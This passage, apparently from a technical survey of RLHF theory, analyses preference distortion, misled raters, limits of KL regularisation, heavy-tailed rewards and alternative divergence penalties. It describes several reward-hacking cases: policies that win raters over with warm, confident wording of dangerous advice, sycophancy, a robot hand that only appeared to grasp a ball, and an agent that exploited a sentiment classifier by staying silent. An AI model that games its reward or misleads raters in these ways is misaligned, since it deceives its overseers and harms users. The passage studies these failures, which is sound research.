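Some distortion is unavoidable. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

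$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

even with unlimited data. For $s=5$ this is about 2.5. To see why, suppose that 20% of users value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. A then wins almost exactly half its comparisons, and so does every other response. Yet A's average utility is 0.20 and everyone else's favourite manages 0.08. The comparisons cannot reveal this, because the logistic curve flattens out. A user who cares ten times as much is only somewhat more consistent.

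Without a KL constraint, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of that factor, and for large $s$ its worst case is at least about $s$. Add a limit on KL divergence and it can grow exponentially in $s$. Here is a numerical version of the construction that Gölz and colleagues use, with $s=10$:

| Response | Utility for 4,999 users in 5,000 | Utility for 1 user in 5,000 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
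| P | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| S | 1 | 0 | 0.9998 |

In a direct contest, P beats Q about 73% of the time. But if S appears 30,000 times as often as P or Q in the comparison data, nearly everything the reward model learns about P and Q comes from their contests with S. Both almost always lose those contests, but Q wins slightly more often (25 times in 100,000, compared with 22 for P) because of the one enthusiast in 5,000. Q therefore gets the higher learned reward.

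That would not matter if the policy could give S. But if the reference policy almost never gives S and splits its responses between P and Q, a policy with a budget of $\log 2$ nats can put nearly all its probability on either P or Q but can hardly raise S. RLHF then chooses Q, whose average utility is one five-hundredth of P's. If the two members of a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion can be unbounded.

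An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, avoids this. Instead of using scores, it looks for a policy that wins at least half the time in direct comparisons with any other policy within the KL limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable amount, whatever the data distribution, the reference policy or the KL limit.

Their example against RLHF relies on comparison data very different from what the reference policy produces, and they left open what happens when the two match. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues take up that question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply that shares an author, Nika Haghtalab, with the original. They analyse RLHF with clipped rewards and find that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch, not from RLHF itself. In what they call a representative regime, the distortion is of order $sB$ up to logarithmic factors,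 where $B$ bounds the logarithm of the density ratio between the comparison data and the reference policy. A thousandfold mismatch adds about 7 to $B$. With no mismatch, the distortion is of order $s$, which is the best possible up to a constant.

This is a substantial defence of RLHF as a way of serving the average user, and it gives developers a reason to collect comparisons of responses that the reference policy produces. But it is a weak argument for safety. If the true utilities in the three-response example are rescaled to run from 0 for C to 1 for A, the optimum at $\beta=0.5$ has an average utility of 0.57, against 1 for always giving A, which is a distortion of 1.75. That is excellent by the standards of this literature, but the policy still recommends something dangerous in 42% of conversations.

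Outside evaluations can share the problem. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks language models by fitting one Bradley–Terry model to the votes of many different users. Gölz and colleagues note that its top model could also be much less useful on average than another on the list. A high rank on such a leaderboard is therefore not fully independent evidence that preference training worked.

### Raters who are misled

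The other way for raters' preferences to depart from what is good is for raters to be mistaken. Suppose they choose C over A in a fraction $f$ of comparisons, because it sounds right to them. A reward model that fits this perfectly gives C a lead of $\log\frac{f}{1-f}$, and the regularised optimum multiplies the odds of C against A by

$$\Big(\frac{f}{1-f}\Big)^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta=0.5$ with $f=10\%$, the factor is $1/81$. Training reduces the dangerous answer to about one response in 6,000, compared with one in 270 billion if the raters' choices had followed true utility. So even a small share of mistaken judgements limits how much harm optimisation can remove. Above $f=50\%$, optimisation increases the harm.

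$f$ depends on the wording of the advice as well as on the raters, and the policy controls the wording. If raters prefer a blunt version of the dangerous advice to A 10% of the time, and a warm, confident version to A 88% of the time, the formula raises the odds of the warm version against the blunt one by a factor of more than 4,000. Even if the reference policy gave the blunt version a thousand times as often as the warm one, the trained policy would mostly give the warm one. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training favours whatever raters approve of, and raters who cannot check the substance judge by presentation.

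Gao and colleagues cite a classic 2017 experiment by Paul Christiano and co-authors, in which a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback won the evaluators' approval by only appearing to grasp a ball. Sycophancy in language models, as in the GPT-4o update described earlier, fits the same pattern, since agreement pleases the rater. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that retraining could make this worse, because sycophancy would be the best strategy for a policy able to steer its reward model towards overestimates. They offer this as a theoretical explanation and did not test it on human raters.

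The overoptimisation experiments of Gao and colleagues and of Aouad and colleagues could not have detected a policy learning to mislead its raters. In both, a frozen "gold" model supplied the labels and also served as the ground truth, so a response that fooled it would have counted as good. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study. If human raters replaced the gold model and the policy learned to mislead them, the gold score would keep rising.

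## What the KL penalty limits and what it leaves open

The KL penalty is the only part of the objective that does not depend on the raters or the reward model. If it keeps the policy close to a reference policy that almost never does harm, errors in the learned reward should matter less. This is the best argument for the penalty, and it is partly correct. How much the penalty limits the effect of those errors depends on how much divergence a training run allows, how that divergence is spread over prompts, and whether the reference policy is as harmless as assumed.

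### An exact limit on rare events

Let $E$ be any set of responses, for instance all those that recommend something dangerous. Write $q$ for the probability that the reference policy gives a response in $E$, and $p$ for the trained policy's probability. The KL divergence splits into a part that depends only on $p$ and $q$ and a part that measures how the relative odds have changed inside $E$ and outside it. The second part is never negative, so

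$$p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The left side is the binary KL divergence. If $q$ is zero, any positive $p$ makes it infinite, so whatever the reference policy can never do stays impossible. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, count this as an advantage over other measures of distance. Under a limit on total variation distance, for example, training could move probability up to that limit onto the highest-scoring response, even if the reference policy never gave it.

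Language models give every text some positive probability, so in practice the interesting events are very unlikely ones. Solving the inequality for the largest possible $p$ gives:

| Reference probability | At 0.1 nats | At 1 nat | At 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.47% | 4.3% | 39% |
| 1 in $10^{100}$ | 0.045% | 0.45% | 4.4% |

The limit depends on $q$ only through its logarithm, so even a very small $q$ gives modest protection. To guarantee that an event with probability one in a million under the reference policy occurs in at most one in a thousand responses, a developer would have to keep the divergence below 0.006 nats. Gao and colleagues' best-of-$n$ experiments reached about 10 nats.

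A policy reaches the limit exactly when it multiplies the probability of every response in $E$ by one factor above 1 and the probability of every other response by one factor below 1. The regularised optimum does this whenever the learned reward has one value on $E$ and a single lower value outside it. In the three-response example at $\beta=0.5$, the change in C's probability accounts for 1.27 of the 1.33 nats.

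The case for the penalty is stronger when we also know the learned rewards. Suppose the reference policy gave C once in a million responses, with B making up the difference. At $\beta=0.5$, the optimum would give C about 7 times in 100,000. Its KL divergence of 0.095 nats would alone allow a rate of up to 1.1%, but the rate is much lower because the optimum multiplies C's odds relative to A by only $e^{2/\beta}$. So the penalty protects well if the reference policy almost never does harm, the learned rewards span a small range relative to $\beta$, and training reaches the intended optimum.

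The KL penalty does not correct the learned reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL regularisation a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty proxy reward by limiting how far the policy can move from the reference policy. The penalty depends only on the probabilities that the two policies assign to answers, so it penalises an excellent answer that the reference policy rarely gives as much as an equally rare dangerous one.

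### The average over prompts hides concentration

The objective penalises the KL divergence averaged over prompts, and developers usually monitor the same average. If the policy diverges from the reference policy by 50 nats on 1% of prompts and matches it on the rest, the average is only 0.5 nats. A divergence of 50 nats on a prompt is enough for the policy to always give a response that the reference policy gave with probability $2\times10^{-22}$.

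If a response has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model, a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats on that prompt. A mean divergence of 0.5 nats across prompts is therefore compatible with a policy that gives such a response every time on 3.6% of prompts. If the divergence were 0.5 nats on every prompt, the event bound would keep the response's probability below 5.1% on each.

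The bound still holds for the overall rate of harm, because a prompt and its response can be treated as a single draw. But people who send the affected prompts would encounter the harm every time. A controller that adjusts $\beta$ to keep the mean divergence near a target would not react, but developers could see the problem if they logged the largest divergences.

### Heavy-tailed rewards

The event bound limits how often an event happens but not how much learned reward it earns. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this gap can make the penalty completely ineffective.

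Write $\bar F(t)$ for the probability that a response from the reference policy has a learned reward above $t$. The reward is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}e^{at}\,\bar F(t)=\infty\quad\text{for every } a>0$$

meaning that extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns are a standard example, while the normal distribution has light tails. For any heavy-tailed distribution $Q$ with a finite mean, any target $M$ and any $\varepsilon>0$, Kwa and colleagues prove that there is a distribution $P$ with mean above $M$ and $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)<\varepsilon$.

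The proof picks a high threshold $t$ and a constant $c$, then raises the probability of exceeding $t$ to $c/t$ while keeping relative probabilities the same on each side of $t$. The mean rises by at least about $c$, because a fraction $c/t$ of outcomes now exceeds $t$. The KL divergence is roughly $\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$, where $\bar F(t)$ is the original probability of exceeding $t$. In a heavy tail, $\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$ grows more slowly than any positive multiple of $t$, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ increases.

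With $c=10$, here is the cost for a heavy tail, $\bar F(t)=t^{-3}$, and for a light one, $\bar F(t)=e^{-t}$:

| Threshold $t$ | New share of responses above $t$ | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 nats | 10.0 nats |

The mean rises by about 15 in both heavy-tailed cases and by about 10 in both light-tailed ones. Getting the same rise from rarer but more extreme outcomes requires less KL divergence only under the heavy tail.

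The result applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and every distribution over finished texts can be produced by some policy. If true utility is light-tailed, its average approaches the reference model's as the divergence goes to zero. Some policies then have enormous learned reward, almost no divergence and no more true utility than the model had before training. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" refers to losing all the benefit of training. The theorem does not show that the policy becomes worse than the reference.

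When the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, the KL-regularised objective has no finite maximum. For any $M$, however large, some policy has a mean reward of at least $M$ and a KL divergence of at most $\varepsilon$ from the reference policy, so it scores at least $M-\beta\varepsilon$. The closed form gives the same result, because the optimum's value is $\beta\log Z$, and $Z$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference policy, is infinite. This holds for every $\beta$, so a stronger penalty does not help. If a training run levels off, it has not reached an optimum, which undermines the inference from convergence to safety.

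It is less clear where the policy would end up. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing, which could also let true utility grow. They worry more about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. Once the learned reward is large, a policy can stay at that target by letting ordinary answers get worse and making its rare exploits more extreme. This argument is informal, and they present it as a toy model.

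### When the penalty works

Suppose the learned reward is true utility plus an error, $r=u+\epsilon$, where the error is independent of utility under the reference policy and both have tails light enough for $Z$ to be finite, as with normal distributions. Then $e^{r/\beta}=e^{u/\beta}\,e^{\epsilon/\beta}$, and the optimal policy reweights utility as it would without the error. Kwa and colleagues conclude that if true utility has no upper limit, its average can grow without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero.

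Independence is a lot to ask. In the three-response example, the whole error sits on the response with the lowest utility. Weaker conditions that look sufficient can also fail. Kwa and colleagues let utility be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and add a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4 only when utility lies between −1 and 1. The learned reward is then right on average at every level of utility, yet selecting ever more strictly for high reward leaves average utility bounded. (They give the limit as 0. A direct calculation gives 1, because the selected cases pile up at the top of the interval, but either way the growth stops.)

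One suspected cause of the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured is dependence between a reward model's error and the true quality of a response. Responses that the reward model greatly overrates may have features that people dislike. If so, a light-tailed error distribution alone would not prevent true quality from declining.

### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, where the distribution was ambiguous.

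Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, "Catastrophic Goodhart" also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one it found was so improbable under Llama that using it just 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence while raising the average reward by only about 0.026. The KL penalty is enough to prevent an exploit that gains so little for so much divergence. But there are more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, so the search cannot rule out a better one, and a light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

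Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. But when they trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to attack a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, the target model's scores became more heavy-tailed and kept rising despite a KL penalty, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. The attack was artificial in one important way, since it fed raw token numbers to the target model and left out the prompt, but it shows that training can create extreme scores that ordinary sampling would not reveal.

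### Bounded rewards

A model with a finite context window has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards are always bounded. They can still behave as if they were heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach, which is what matters in practice. Developers can prevent this by clipping the scores.

Clipping the reward is a problem when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses if its reward were clipped. Clipping causes the same problem with harm, because a floor on the reward gives the worst responses the same score as moderately bad ones.

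More importantly, a bounded reward can still be wrong. The learned rewards in the three-response example run only from 0.5 to 3, yet the policy still gives C 42% probability at $\beta=0.5$. Clipping the rewards at 2 would reduce this to 9%, and clipping them at 1 would reduce it to 1.3%. With the cap at 1, average true utility would be 0.76, above the reference policy's 0.695. But to choose that cap, a developer would have to know that no good answer should get a reward above 1.

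### Close to the model, far from the people

The reference policy, which we have so far treated as trustworthy, is in practice a model trained to imitate the people whose judgement we want the policy to stay near. Cohen and colleagues point out that the KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Distances on a map do, so two towns that are both near a third cannot be far from each other. With KL divergence, keeping the policy close to the reference model, and the reference model close to the people it imitates, does not guarantee that the policy is close to those people.

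Suppose the people who wrote the demonstrations would never answer C, and would choose between A and B in the same ratio as the reference policy. The divergence from those people to the reference policy is $\log(1/0.99)$, or about 0.01 nats, which looks like excellent imitation, yet the reference policy still answers C 1% of the time. A trained policy that stays close to the reference can do the same, and the divergence from that policy to the people is then infinite.

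Because of the direction of the divergence, a model trained to predict text incurs little extra loss by giving some probability to text people would never write. Reinforcement learning can then find that text and make it common.

The same property causes problems when the reference policy changes. Some developers periodically reset the reference to the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues show that, if each round of training between resets reaches its optimum, $k$ rounds are equivalent to a single round with $\beta$ divided by $k$. In the three-response example, four rounds at $\beta=2$ end at the optimum for $\beta=0.5$. Each round moves the policy by at most 0.13 nats, and the four movements add up to 0.26 nats, but the final policy is 1.33 nats from the original reference. In their experiments, resets led to a higher true reward than a lower $\beta$ did, so the equivalence does not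 capture everything that happens in training. Still, the logged divergence from the latest reference can be small when the divergence from the original is large.

### What a careful imitator cannot rule out

Cohen and colleagues argue that even an ideal imitator leaves the problem unsolved. Their imitator is Bayesian and based on Solomonoff induction, a formal theory of prediction. It gives every computer program that might be generating the demonstrators' actions an initial weight proportional to $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits, then shifts weight towards programs that have predicted well. Trusted people choose the first actions. An agent trained for reward then takes over, with a limit on its KL divergence from the imitator.

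Take any simple event that has never happened before. The theorem shows that once it happens, some policy can obtain nearly the highest achievable reward while staying close to the imitator. The proof goes as follows:

1. For each program in the imitator's mixture, write a modified version that behaves identically until the event happens and then pursues reward. The extra code has to describe the reward, the event and a number used in the search for a good policy, along with a fixed amount of machinery. Call its length $\Delta$ bits.
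2. Because the modified program is only $\Delta$ bits longer, its initial weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's.
3. The event has never happened, so both programs have made the same predictions about everything the demonstrators did. No amount of past data can have changed their relative weights.
4. When the event happens, at least a share $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total weight is on programs that now pursue reward. The reward-seeking policy's density ratio therefore never exceeds $2^{\Delta}$, and its total divergence is at most $\Delta\log 2$ nats. (The theorem as stated has a constant about twice as large.)

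If $\Delta$ were 50 bits, the policy would need about 35 nats in total over its remaining actions, or an average of 0.000035 nats per action over a million actions.

More demonstrations help only by covering more of the simple events, which increases the length of the shortest description of any event that hasn't yet occurred. Cohen and colleagues prove that this length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

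Applying this theorem to a real language model requires several assumptions. No one can run Solomonoff induction, and a neural network may give simple but unprecedented behaviour much less probability than $2^{-\Delta}$. Reinforcement learning may not find the policy whose existence the theorem proves. The danger also depends on the premise that nearly maximal reward requires unacceptable behaviour. The reward has a short description if the agent observes its rewards and adds them up, but in ordinary RLHF a network with billions of parameters computes the reward. Describing that network could take so many bits that the bound would be useless, unless some simple behaviour happens to score well.

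### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested whether simple behaviour can incur only a small KL penalty. They trained an agent with PPO to continue a conversation as a teacher talking to a student. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, played the student and also served as the reference policy. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a sentiment classifier rated the reply. Each conversation ran to 256 tokens.

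An ordinary KL penalty proved hard to tune. If the agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty became negligible by comparison, but with a larger penalty coefficient $\beta$, the agent never learned anything. The researchers therefore built a network whose total KL divergence over the whole conversation could not exceed a fixed limit of either 10 or 20 nats.

The agent learned to leave the teacher's turns empty. The student's replies were then usually empty too, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more turns and therefore more rewards. The first few empty turns used most of the budget. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so further empty turns added very little to the KL divergence.

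GPT-3.5-turbo judged the untrained model's transcripts better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85%. In few real conversations does a teacher respond with repeated silence. If human teachers did so in fewer than one conversation in 22,000 (about $e^{10}$), the 10-nat agent was within 10 nats of the untrained model but more than 10 nats from the human teachers.

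When the same total KL budget was spread over a longer conversation, the 10-nat agent produced empty turns about as often, and the 20-nat agent produced them more often. Ten nats over 256 tokens is 0.04 nats per token. Because the per-token figure can be this small even after a policy has permanently changed its behaviour, Cohen and colleagues recommend tracking the total.

Silence is annoying rather than dangerous. The experiment is also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which was discarded because the agent had learned too little. It leaves part of the theory untested, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. But the experiment is direct evidence that a policy can get much worse within a fairly tight KL limit.

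### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic reference policy. It keeps a set of demonstrator models that remain plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns it. These probabilities usually sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability of asking a person for help.

In the three-response example, suppose one plausible model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, while another gives 0.55, 0.45 and 0. The minimum values are 0.55, 0.39 and 0, so the reference asks for help the remaining 6% of the time, and the policy can no longer give C.

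If the set includes the true model of the demonstrators, the pessimistic probabilities never exceed the true ones. Any policy within $b$ nats of the pessimistic reference is then within $b$ nats of the true model, a guarantee that ordinary imitation lacks. A suitable setting keeps the true model in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$.

People must be available to answer the imitator's requests for help, though these become rarer over time (the sum of the cubes of the help probabilities is finite). The method could also keep a model from outperforming its demonstrators. The largest obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a real language model. Several separately trained models might approximate the set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.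 And if the demonstrators sometimes give harmful answers, a reference that imitates them faithfully will allow those answers.

### Chi-squared regularisation

Another response is to keep the reference policy but measure distance from it differently. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* for the chi-squared divergence, which already appeared in the bounds on how reward errors carry over from the reference policy to the trained one.

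If an event's probability rises from one in a million under the reference policy to 9.5% under the new policy, the KL divergence can be as low as 1 nat, but the chi-squared divergence is about 9,000. If the reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.1 on the reference policy's responses, its average error under the new policy could be about 9.5. KL regularisation permits this policy with a moderate penalty, whereas a chi-squared limit tight enough to keep errors small would exclude it.

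Huang and colleagues use a mixed penalty, $\beta\big(\tfrac12\chi^2+\mathrm{KL}\big)$. In terms of the density ratio $w(y)$, the optimum satisfies

$$w(y)+\log w(y)=\frac{r(y)-\mu}{\beta}$$

with $\mu$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Under a KL penalty alone, only the logarithm would appear on the left. When $w$ is large, the extra term makes it grow linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. If rewards span a range $R$, the largest ratio is of order $1+R/\beta$, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ for KL.

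In the three-response example at $\beta=0.5$, the mixed penalty gives C a probability of 3.9% instead of 42%. Much of that improvement comes from the penalty being stronger, because a KL penalty with $\beta\approx1.37$ produces the same average learned reward, 0.945, and gives C 4.7%. At equal learned reward, the mixed penalty is therefore only modestly better, and its average true utility of 0.43 is still below the reference policy's 0.695.

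The advantage can be much larger when the data do not cover some responses. Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the reference policy chooses a safe action worth 0.5 half the time and each of two rare actions with probability $\frac{1}{2n}$. One rare action is worth 1 and the other 0. With only $n$ comparisons, there is a fair chance that the data include neither rare action, so the reward model may assign the highest reward to the worthless one.

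Suppose it does, with $n=1{,}000$. Under a KL penalty with $\beta=0.072$, the policy chooses the worthless action half the time, and more often if $\beta$ is smaller. Under the mixed penalty with $\beta=0.032$, it chooses that action less than 1% of the time. A KL penalty with $\beta=0.14$ would also do fairly well here, reducing the rate to about 3%. But Huang and colleagues extend the construction to a case where no choice of $\beta$ gives a comparable result.

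They turn the idea into an algorithm, $\chi$PO, by changing one line of DPO, replacing $\log w$ with $w+\log w$. Given $n$ comparisons and a suitable $\beta$, they prove that the average true reward falls short of any comparison policy's by at most an amount of order

$$V\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $C$ is 1 plus the comparison policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration, $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and $V$ bounds the rewards that those policies imply. A policy that always gives A has $C\approx1.7$, while one that always gives a response with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference has $C$ equal to a million. The algorithm's guarantee depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy, so it can hold up even when other policies are poorly covered. The corresponding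 guarantees for KL methods depend on the worst-covered policy that training might choose.

This bounds overoptimisation, but only under strong assumptions. The raters' choices must follow a Bradley–Terry model whose scores are the true reward, which excludes raters whom the policy misleads. The set of policies must contain the optimum, and the best $\beta$ depends on quantities unknown in advance. The factor $e^{2R}$ exceeds 20,000 when rewards span a range of 5. The bound also concerns average reward, so it does not directly limit how often rare disasters occur.

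### Rényi divergences and other alternatives

Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to the Rényi divergences, a family with an order $\alpha$ that sets how heavily large density ratios count:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[w^\alpha\big]$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ becomes the KL divergence. At $\alpha=2$ it equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$, and as $\alpha$ goes to infinity it approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio. The order greatly affects how probable a rare event can become. With a budget of 1 nat, the probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise to 9.5% under KL, 0.13% at order 2, and less than 3 in a million at infinite order.

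Higher orders also fix the failure with heavy tails. In the earlier example with $\bar F(t)=t^{-3}$, moving the threshold from 1,000 to 100,000 cut the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0024 nats but raised the chi-squared divergence from about 100,000 to 10 million. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the gain in learned reward to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times the reward's standard deviation under the reference policy, so the gain is finite whenever that standard deviation is. Zhang and colleagues prove bounds for every order above 1 when the tail shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-t^\theta}$, up to scaling, for some $\theta>0$. This condition allows heavy tails when $\theta$ is below 1. The bounds limit the inflation of the learned reward but do not guarantee true utility.

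In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained with GRPO against a small reward model, with a stronger reward model as the gold standard. The small model's scores were made heavy-tailed by raising their magnitude to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which left the ranking of responses unchanged. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With penalties of order 2 to 10 instead, it generally rose and levelled off.

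The experiments used $\beta=1$ throughout. A Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so at a fixed $\beta$ the higher orders were also stronger penalties, which may account for part of the improvement. The attack on the Llama-based reward model showed a similar contrast. At orders 2 and 4, both scores rose together and then levelled off.

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies a broad class of penalties in a setting where the policy keeps collecting new comparisons. It proves that, for every penalty in the class, the total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows only like $\log T$. Compared with KL, the constants in the bounds are smaller for the mixed chi-squared penalty and larger for the opposite-direction divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. The mixed penalty also does better than KL in simulations with 10 actions. The theory assumes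 that the true reward is among those the reward model can learn, and it measures the shortfall under each penalty by that penalty's own regularised objective. A smaller constant therefore means that training approaches the optimum of that objective faster, even if that optimum has low true utility.

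## Behaviour on prompts that training did not cover

Suppose that the learned reward equals true utility for every response, that the software implements the intended objective, and that training reaches the exact optimum on every training prompt. Users will still send other prompts, and the objective contains no term for those.

### What the objective leaves out

Imagine a policy with a separate set of logits for every possible prompt, like an enormous table. If a prompt $x'$ is not among the training prompts $x_1,\dots,x_n$, its logits appear nowhere in $J$, so

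$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_{x',y}} = 0 \quad\text{for every response } y \text{ and every setting of the parameters}$$

The policy could recommend something dangerous every time it received $x'$, a prompt that training did not cover, and the gradient with respect to its logits on $x'$ would still be zero. The KL penalty would not change this, because it averages over the same training prompts. Gradient ascent from the reference policy would leave those logits unchanged, so the policy would behave exactly as the reference policy does on every new prompt.

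A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, which is why training on a sample of prompts is expected to help with others. A change that improves the answer to one medical question will usually affect the answers to other medical questions. How it affects them depends on the architecture, what the network learned in pretraining and the path the optimiser took. A zero gradient on the training prompts therefore does not determine how the policy behaves on other prompts.

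### Two prompts and two policies

In this example, the training set includes the question about persistent pain asked in an ordinary chat, but not the same question sent by a program that will insert the answer into a form. The learned reward is now correct, so A earns 1, B earns 0.5 and C earns −10 on both prompts, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

The network has two parameters. One of them, $u$, responds to the medical content, which the prompts share. The other, $v$, responds to the format, and its effect changes sign between chat and form. To the reference policy's logits the network adds

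$$(u+v)\,\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\ \text{ on the first prompt,}\qquad (u-v)\,\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\ \text{ on the second}$$

Training depends only on the sum $u+v$. Whenever the sum is 1, the policy is the exact regularised optimum on the first prompt, the objective is at its maximum of 0.852, and both entries of the gradient are zero.

| $u$ | $v$ | Objective | Gradient | C on the first prompt | C on the second prompt |
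|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.852 | 0 | 1 in 270 billion | 1 in 270 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.852 | 0 | 1 in 270 billion | 1% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.852 | 0 | 1 in 270 billion | nearly always |

The policies in the top and bottom rows behave in opposite ways on the second prompt. No test on the first prompt could distinguish them, because any given response to it is equally likely under both policies. Both parameters are used during training, so a developer could not find the problem by looking for unused weights.

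Which policy does training find? Gradient ascent from $u=v=0$ raises both parameters at the same rate and stops at the middle row, where the second prompt still gets the reference policy's behaviour. If the network responds to the format three times as strongly as to the content, ascent stops at a policy that gives C on the second prompt more than 99.999% of the time. With the strengths reversed, C appears there about once in 3 billion responses. All three runs converge to the same objective value. (The condition of Li and colleagues that features vary in every direction exists to exclude flat lines of optima like this one, and a training set containing only the first prompt violates it.)

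### New prompts from the same distribution

If the training prompts are random draws from the prompts that users will send, a large enough sample should represent the rest. Generalisation bounds put a number on "large enough". One from February 2026, in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, compares the objective $\widehat J$ that developers compute from a sample, using a learned reward and clipped log ratios, with the objective $J^\star$ that they would get from the true reward, exact log ratios and every prompt. For rewards between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

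$$|\widehat J - J^\star| \;\le\; (1+2\beta\tau)\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}} \;+\; \mathcal{C}(\theta)\sqrt{L} \;+\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(|\ell|-\tau,0)\big]$$

The first term is the sampling error from using $n$ prompts with $K$ responses each. With 10,000 prompts, four responses per prompt, $\delta=0.05$, $\beta=0.5$ and a clipping threshold $\tau$ of 1, it is 0.044. The last term is the shift from clipping the log ratios.

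The middle term extends the earlier Cauchy–Schwarz bound on reward errors to prompts as well as responses. Here $L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the distribution of its own training data, and

$$\mathcal{C}(\theta)=\sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\theta\,\|\,D_{\text{train}})}$$

measures how far the prompts and responses seen in deployment, $D_\theta$, differ from those data, $D_{\text{train}}$.

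The coverage factor $\mathcal{C}(\theta)$ is at most the product of two factors, one for the change in responses caused by optimisation and one for the change in prompts. Suppose one kind of prompt makes up 10% of deployment but only 0.1% of the labelled data. The prompt factor is then about 3.3. If the labelled data contains no prompts of that kind, the prompt factor is infinite and the bound gives no information.

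If the reward is correct, $L$ is zero, so the middle term vanishes for any finite coverage factor. The sampling term still requires the $n$ prompts to be independent draws from the deployment distribution and the policy to be fixed before they are drawn. Training breaks the second requirement because the optimiser picks the policy for its performance on those prompts.

The paper therefore gives a version of the bound for policies chosen using the data. It represents the outcome of training as a distribution $Q$ over parameter settings, compares $Q$ with a distribution $P$ fixed in advance, and adds $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ inside the square root. Choosing the best of 100 saved checkpoints adds at most $\log 100\approx4.6$, which raises the sampling term in the example from 0.044 to about 0.066. Training a whole network can add far more. With 10,000 prompts, a divergence of 20,000 nats makes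 the bound wider than the range of the reward, and a model with two billion parameters reaches that divergence at an average of 0.00001 nats per parameter.

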